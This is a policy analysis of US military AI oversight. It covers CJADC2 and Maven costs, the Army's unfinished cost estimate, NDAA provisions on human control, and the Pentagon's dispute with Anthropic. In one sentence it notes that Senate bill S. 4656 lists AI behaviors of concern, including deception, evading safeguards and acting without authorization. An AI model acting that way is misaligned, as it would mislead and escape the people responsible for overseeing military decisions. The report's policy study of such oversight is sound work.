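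The Pentagon has tried to preserve its choice of suppliers. In May 2024 the digital and AI office started a project called Open DAGIR to let more companies supply applications that work with government data. It has also pressed suppliers to improve the interfaces through which their programs exchange data, and told GAO that this was succeeding. The 2027 budget includes money for other companies to build applications that run on Maven. This should increase competition among those companies, but it also gives the Pentagon more to lose if it replaces Maven itself.

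The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the supplier of Maven's language model, showed that dependence on a supplier can cause problems unrelated to price. When the Pentagon moved to drop the company, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he could not easily switch on other models because connecting them to classified systems took so much work. "Never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model," he said, as quoted by CSIS, a promise that covers the language models inside Maven but not Maven itself.

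### The Army's unfinished estimate

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control is the clearest example of a large CJADC2 investment whose total cost is unknown. In August 2026, GAO counted about $3.3 billion for it in the Army's fiscal 2026 budget request.

| Part of the network | Request for fiscal 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Applications | $215 |
| Data | $140 |
| Computing and storage | $1,211 |
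| Radios, satellite links and other transport | $1,742 |
| Total | $3,308 |

The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but it had no estimate of the effort's total lifetime cost. Officials said equipping the 4th Infantry Division would cost more than $1 billion. If all 15 units cost the same, the total would be at least $15 billion. Six more years of spending at the 2026 rate would come to about $20 billion. The $5 billion gap between these figures shows how uncertain the cost still is for Congress. Neither figure is reliable, because an armored division will probably cost more than an airborne one and the 2026 request includes replacing older equipment across the Army.

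The schedule is just as uncertain. The Army planned to equip the 4th, 7th and 25th Infantry Divisions and I Corps by the end of fiscal 2027. That would leave 11 units for the next five years, or slightly more than two a year. Officials assumed exactly two a year in the annual costs they gave GAO, which would leave one unit unequipped. The Army has since started giving a basic version to III Armored Corps. Without a unit-by-unit schedule, Congress can't tell whether that puts the Army ahead or only changes the order.

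Army officials said they wanted to learn from the two prototype divisions before estimating long-term costs. The rules for software programs require an estimate before the main development phase, which the Army expected to begin by the end of September 2026. But that estimate would cover only the parts the Army was buying as software programs. Other parts would have separate estimates, and nobody was due to produce one for the whole network. Transport, which relies mostly on hardware, made up 53% of the 2026 request.

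GAO recommended a detailed fielding schedule and a preliminary estimate of the total cost, which it said could be a range. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations. GAO wants the estimate to accompany the budget request for fiscal 2028, which is normally due in early 2027.

### The case for working by experiment

The Pentagon has a good reason for not fixing every detail in advance. A plan written in 2019 would not have accounted for today's language models, and the old radio program shows the risk of committing to technology that isn't ready. The digital and AI office has instead relied on its quarterly Global Information Dominance Experiments, which use live data on working networks. Each experiment builds on the last, and commands can start using whatever works. Central Command's combined view of operations and supplies came from this effort.

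Experiments also reveal problems that planners miss. GAO reports that soldiers who tried the Army's interim network found that commercial equipment needed strengthening and waterproofing for mud and dense forest. The Army also revised its description of what the new network should do twice after May 2024, partly because of tests. GAO approved of this approach and compared it to how successful companies develop products.

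The Army wants its budget to be flexible too. Lawmakers warned in a statement accompanying an appropriations bill that moving money during the year without enough oversight creates uncertainty for programs and companies, and makes delays more likely. General Randy George, speaking as Army chief of staff, said the Army would keep working with Congress on the issue, Defense Daily reported. He wanted, for example, a pool of money for drones that the Army could spend on whatever was "working really well". George's request makes sense for technology that changes every few months. But Congress would have to approve money before knowing what the Army would buy, which would be easier to accept if the Army later reported what it had bought and how well it worked.

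GAO responds that experimenting and estimating costs can happen together. The companies it studied make a rough estimate early, revise it as they learn, and may stop a project if the numbers no longer justify it. Even a range as wide as $10 billion to $25 billion would help Congress decide whether to start, and the range should narrow after each round of tests. The Pentagon's November 2025 acquisition strategy puts speed first but also calls for early and accurate cost estimates.

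GAO has the better argument, particularly now that the Pentagon is buying software for whole headquarters. According to The Watch, CJADC2 moved from experiments to developing operational capabilities in 2025. Uncertainty justifies a wide cost range for a prototype, but it is a weak reason to give no total cost for a network that 15 large units are supposed to use.

### Who should run it

In 2022 Hoehn suggested that Congress might want one organization to manage the programs, the network's design and the money. Some members had shown interest in department-wide offices like the one that runs the F-35 fighter program.

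In February 2026, the Air & Space Forces Association, which advocates for the Air Force and Space Force, asked Congress to order a study of who should run CJADC2. Its letter to the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2* (2026), compared the effort with Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system for the United States. A four-star general runs Golden Dome, with a $175 billion budget and a deadline at the start of 2029, and reports directly to the deputy secretary of defense. CJADC2 is one of many jobs for the chief digital and AI officer, who since August 2025 has reported to an under secretary instead.

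Two weeks after the letter, Deputy Secretary Feinberg asked Michael to consider moving Maven into "a potential CJADC2 Program Office", according to CSIS. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. Blumenstein (2026) reported in *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* that the Air Force set up an integrated program office on October 1, 2025, to lead that network, which is one part of CJADC2.

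A single office would give Congress someone to question and could combine the software budget. But the Joint Tactical Radio System also had a joint office and still failed. The new office's value would depend on its powers. If it managed only Maven, it would mostly oversee Palantir's software, while the Army kept control of a more expensive network. It would also need help from the secretary of defense and the intelligence agencies to change secrecy rules, which GAO identified as one of the main obstacles.

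## Congress on human control and the risks of AI

Congress has asked what CJADC2 costs and what part AI should play in military decisions. The laws it has passed so far mostly require the Pentagon to write policies, assess its software and report exceptions, and they set few limits on what the software may do. Committees in both chambers proposed firmer rules in 2026, after the war with Iran began. The same year, Anthropic sued the Pentagon in a dispute that began over the limits the company wanted on its AI.

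### The questions from 2022

Hoehn wrote in January 2022 that Congress has traditionally treated the authority to give orders and the technology that transmits them as separate subjects. AI blurs the two because a commander may act on a recommendation without understanding the information or process behind it. The software then determines much of the decision, even though the commander keeps formal authority.

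Hoehn's report raised four questions about this. The table shows how far law and policy had answered them by early December 2026.

| Question | In law | In Pentagon policy only | No clear public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far should AI shape decisions? | A statement of policy on nuclear weapons | Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons | How much of a plan or target list software may produce |
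| At what level must a person exercise judgment? | Duties to report on autonomous weapons | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | What "appropriate" means |
| Can commanders understand a recommendation? | A general duty to assess AI models | Weapons need controls that operators understand | How much a commander must know about why software proposed a target |
| Are the data valid and secure? | A duty to set security standards for AI | Required checks on incoming data | Whether software may propose a target from a record nobody has recently checked |

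The law addresses security more clearly than the other risks of AI, but secure data can still be wrong. Hoehn worried that bad data could lead an algorithm to recommend targets that waste expensive munitions. The outdated record of the school in Minab had a much worse result, and stronger protection against hackers would not have corrected that record.

### Nuclear weapons

Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section guides the officials who build and run nuclear command systems. It doesn't forbid AI in software that warns of an attack or helps prepare the options a president sees.

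The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would replace that general policy with a ban on using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

A ban would be harder for a later administration to drop than a statement of policy, but it would cover only the final decision. If software wrongly reported an attack and ranked a nuclear strike first among three responses, a president who chose that strike would have made the decision personally, so the ban would not apply. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill in June that would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left out the targeting ban.

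### What the 2026 act requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) analyze the main ones in *The NDAA*, a legal commentary.

| Section | Who must act | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1061 | The Pentagon | Tell the defense committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons | Software that never needed the directive's review |
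| 1513 | The Pentagon and, through its purchasing rules, AI contractors | Set standards against insider threats, data poisoning and tampering | Whether the software's advice is any good |
| 1533 | A team led by the chief digital and AI officer | Develop a way to assess AI models by June 2027 and assess major systems by January 2028 | Minimum scores, and a clear rule for systems with fewer than 500 users a year |
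| 1534 | A task force | Promote isolated computing environments where staff can practice with AI | A clear route from a successful trial to real operations |
| 1535 | A committee of senior officials | Plan for AI more advanced than today's and report by January 31, 2027 | A dedicated staff or budget |

Only section 1533 clearly covers the decision-support software that the military already uses. The Maven Smart System has tens of thousands of users, well above the section's threshold of 500. A targeting tool used by a cell of 20 officers would fall below it, although its mistakes could be just as serious. The section also requires the Pentagon to assess its systems but doesn't set a standard for accuracy, so a program could perform badly and remain in use.

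Section 1061 adds to earlier reporting requirements. Since the fiscal 2024 act, the Pentagon has had to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. A waiver notice must now state, in unclassified form, the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it is expected to last. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the section doesn't require a new notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected.

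Under these rules, Congress would receive notice when the Pentagon waived its review for a new drone, but not when Maven gained a tool that proposes targets for hundreds of aircraft.

The task of the committee under section 1535 includes policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", according to the bill text quoted by DefenseScoop (2025). The term usually means AI that can match people across almost any intellectual task. The committee only has to meet once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before its report is due. At the end of June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline. Senator Jim Banks had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March for a staff briefing on the plans.

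### The House and Senate texts for 2027

The proposals for fiscal 2027 go further, but neither chamber's bill had become law by early December. In June, the House Armed Services Committee approved its bill 44 to 12 and the Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk. The Senate bill then stalled. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a vote of 50 to 46 on July 14 to move toward debating it, short of the 60 votes needed.

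The U.S. House of Representatives' December 8 text has sections on the leadership of the Pentagon's operational testing office and on a pilot program for securing AI data. The provisions described below come from the committees' spring and summer versions. Negotiators could change or drop any of them before a bill reaches the president.

Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May, would give the secretary of defense a year to update the rules for autonomous weapons. The new rules would also have to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The text names planning, target development, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks, which together cover most of what Maven does.

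The secretary would have to sort systems by how independently they act and how serious a mistake would be. Each category would need rules for approval, testing, training, human override and auditable records. Basumallik and colleagues report that a later House version also calls for procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping an attack.

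However, the secretary would decide how strict those rules are. The secretary could require two analysts to check every proposed target against recent imagery, or require only a click from one officer, and either might satisfy the text. The Pentagon could also keep using existing systems while it wrote the rules. It would report to Congress twice a year through 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

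Section 1512 of the House bill would set a goal of putting new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. A model released in January 2027 could reach users in February, almost a year before the deadline for assessing major systems under the 2026 act. The section would still require security tests and compliance with existing testing rules, so officials may miss the goal.

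Section 1501 would create a program for reporting AI incidents, including near misses. It would protect service members and contractors who report problems in good faith. Congress would receive an annual unclassified report, with a classified annex if necessary. For some incidents, officials would have to confirm that a fix was in place before using the system again.

The Senate committee's text is more prescriptive about human control. It would put the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and list what that requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and give operators enough information to monitor it. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.

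That office may struggle to do so because the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association notes. The Senate text also leaves the directive's waiver process unclear and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill's official title, given in FastDemocracy's *S 4707* (2026), also includes both "maximizing autonomy" and reviewing autonomous weapons.

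The House bill explicitly covers decision-support software but lets the secretary set the standards, while the Senate bill sets more of the standards itself and concentrates on autonomous systems. A final law could combine the House's scope with the Senate's requirements. It could equally keep the Senate's focus on autonomous systems and leave the standards to the secretary.

### Congress after Iran and Minab

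Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both bills partly as attempts to check the Pentagon after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. Within a few weeks around the start of June, Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly all introduced bills on military AI or autonomous weapons, as did Coons and Reed. The sponsors were mainly Democrats, but the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted the Coons-Reed text into its draft, along with large parts of the bill Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

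Sen. Kelly's amendment to the defense bill was meant to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Another Senate bill, S. 4656, deals with the AI models themselves. Its text, published by GovInfo, lists behaviors of concern such as deception, evading safeguards and acting without authorization.

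The administration's public answers on Iran were narrower. According to the Arms Control Association, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the Minab strike, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". On March 11, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". On April 8, the White House maintained that American forces had struck only legitimate military targets in Iran.

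These answers did not resolve whether Maven's recommendation had made staff more confident in the outdated record. By late October the Pentagon had still not published the findings lawmakers had demanded.

The 2027 proposals would help with some of this. If Maven had kept the records that the Senate text requires of the systems it covers, investigators could see whether it had proposed the school as a target and which database the label came from. The House's incident program might not have covered the strike, because it defines an incident partly as an event in which an AI system "causes" unintended harm. Officials could argue that the software worked as designed and that the old record caused the harm.

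As these sources describe them, neither proposal would require a recent photograph of each target or a civilian-harm specialist on each targeting team. Those checks could have prevented the strike, while better records would mainly help explain it afterward.

### The dispute with Anthropic

While Congress debated legal limits, Anthropic tried to set some by contract. The company, whose language model Claude was used in Maven, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

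The negotiations broke down in early 2026, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defense contractors from using it for Pentagon work. The Pentagon has since recruited other suppliers, including OpenAI.

The Pentagon has a strong argument that the government, rather than a supplier, should set the limits on military AI. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not a company's executives. An officer in the middle of an operation also needs to know that the software will work, and shouldn't have to ask a supplier whether a particular use counts as "fully autonomous". In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) summarizes the government's central point as being that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential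 operations.

The opposing argument is that companies can normally refuse to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe, and the Pentagon can then buy from someone else. "All lawful purposes" also rules out only what the law prohibits, and much of the current limit on autonomous weapons comes from a directive that the Pentagon can revise or waive.

Someone could think the Pentagon was right to reject the terms and still object to the penalty. Ending a contract protects the military from an unreliable supplier. Restricting other companies' use of the same product goes further, and the courts had to judge this part of the penalty.

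Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against one of the supply chain risk designations. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court considered that designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

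On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued use a national-security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for that conclusion. According to the law firm, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

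The rulings reach opposite conclusions, but they concern different laws, so both can stand for now. The September ruling matters more in practice because one valid designation is enough to keep the restrictions in place.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the secretary did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Pentagon declined to comment on the filing.

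In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over two limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had little to do with the software that recommends targets. Claude was already helping Maven's users produce target lists, and officers could still have used it to rank targets in Iran if the Pentagon had accepted both limits.

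A contract also covers only one supplier. When the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, the limits Anthropic wanted were lost unless the next company asked for the same terms. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, which is a good reason for Congress to settle the question itself. The Senate committee's text would only partly settle it, because it is less specific about domestic surveillance than some of the other Democratic bills.

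### Comparing the oversight tools

Congress has four main ways to control how the Pentagon uses AI.

| Tool | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Notice within 30 days of a waiver | Cheap, and doesn't slow operations | The Pentagon can report a problem without fixing it |
| Funding condition | Withhold part of Maven's budget until a test report arrives | Gives officials a reason to answer | May interrupt software that units depend on |
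| Independent testing | The operational testing office's role in the Senate text | Produces evidence from outside the program | Takes staff and time, and the software keeps changing |
| Limit in law | The proposed ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Binds every supplier and later administrations | Hard to word well and slow to amend |

Reports to Congress are only as useful as the information Congress requests. For example, the House committee wants a report by March 2027 on Project Thunderforge, which uses AI agents to help with military planning. The committee sensibly asks how the project has affected the quality and speed of plans. A separate request for a briefing on AI agents covers security, cost and barriers to rapid deployment, but not how often the agents are wrong.

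Congress could ask the Pentagon what share of its targeting software's recommendations are mistaken, how many of those mistakes reviewers catch, and how long each review takes. The Pentagon could give the figures in a classified annex. If it didn't have them, that would also be important to know.

Funding conditions could add some pressure on the Pentagon. Congress could, for example, withhold a quarter of the $1.5 billion requested for Maven in fiscal 2027, or about $375 million. But commands use Maven every day, so lawmakers might hesitate to withhold the money. A condition that applied only to new features would be more credible.

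Legal limits work best where the rule is simple and unlikely to become outdated, as with the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. They are harder to write for decision-support software, because the same program may both rank targets and plan fuel deliveries. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them.

### The objection from speed

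Hegseth argued in a January 2026 strategy memo that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people intend.

The objection is strongest when a rule would stop forces from defending themselves or from using a system after communications fail. The Senate text would require operators to be able to supervise and stop a system. An enemy that jams the link to a drone takes that ability away. Under a strict reading, the drone might have to turn back when the unit below it most needs help. The House committee wants more AI that can work without a constant connection. Lawmakers could reconcile the two positions by letting a commander set the drone's limits before launch.

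The objection also applies to updates, because a slow review can keep a safer version out of use. Suppose a military strikes 300 targets a day and one strike in 500 is a mistake. An update is meant to halve that rate, but testing it takes 60 days. In that time, the old version leads to 36 mistaken strikes, 18 of which a working update would have prevented.

But the update might instead have a fault that doubles the error rate. If the military skipped the test and took 60 days to notice the fault, it would make 72 mistakes, 36 more than with the old version. Skipping the test would save lives on average only if fewer than one in three updates had such a fault, assuming the test always catches it and each mistake does similar harm.

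If the test took only five days, waiting would lead to only 1.5 mistaken strikes, and testing would be worthwhile as long as more than one update in 25 was faulty. These figures are invented, but they suggest that faster testing is the best answer to the objection. It requires more testers, automated checks and realistic data, which will be hard to provide if Congress accepts the proposed cut to the testing office.

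The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues for robust safeguards in the 2027 act. To address the concern about speed, the House text calls for rapid rechecks after a change to software, models or data. It would also let current operations continue while officials write the new rules. The concern about speed is much weaker for fixed targets, because planners can usually set their own deadline.
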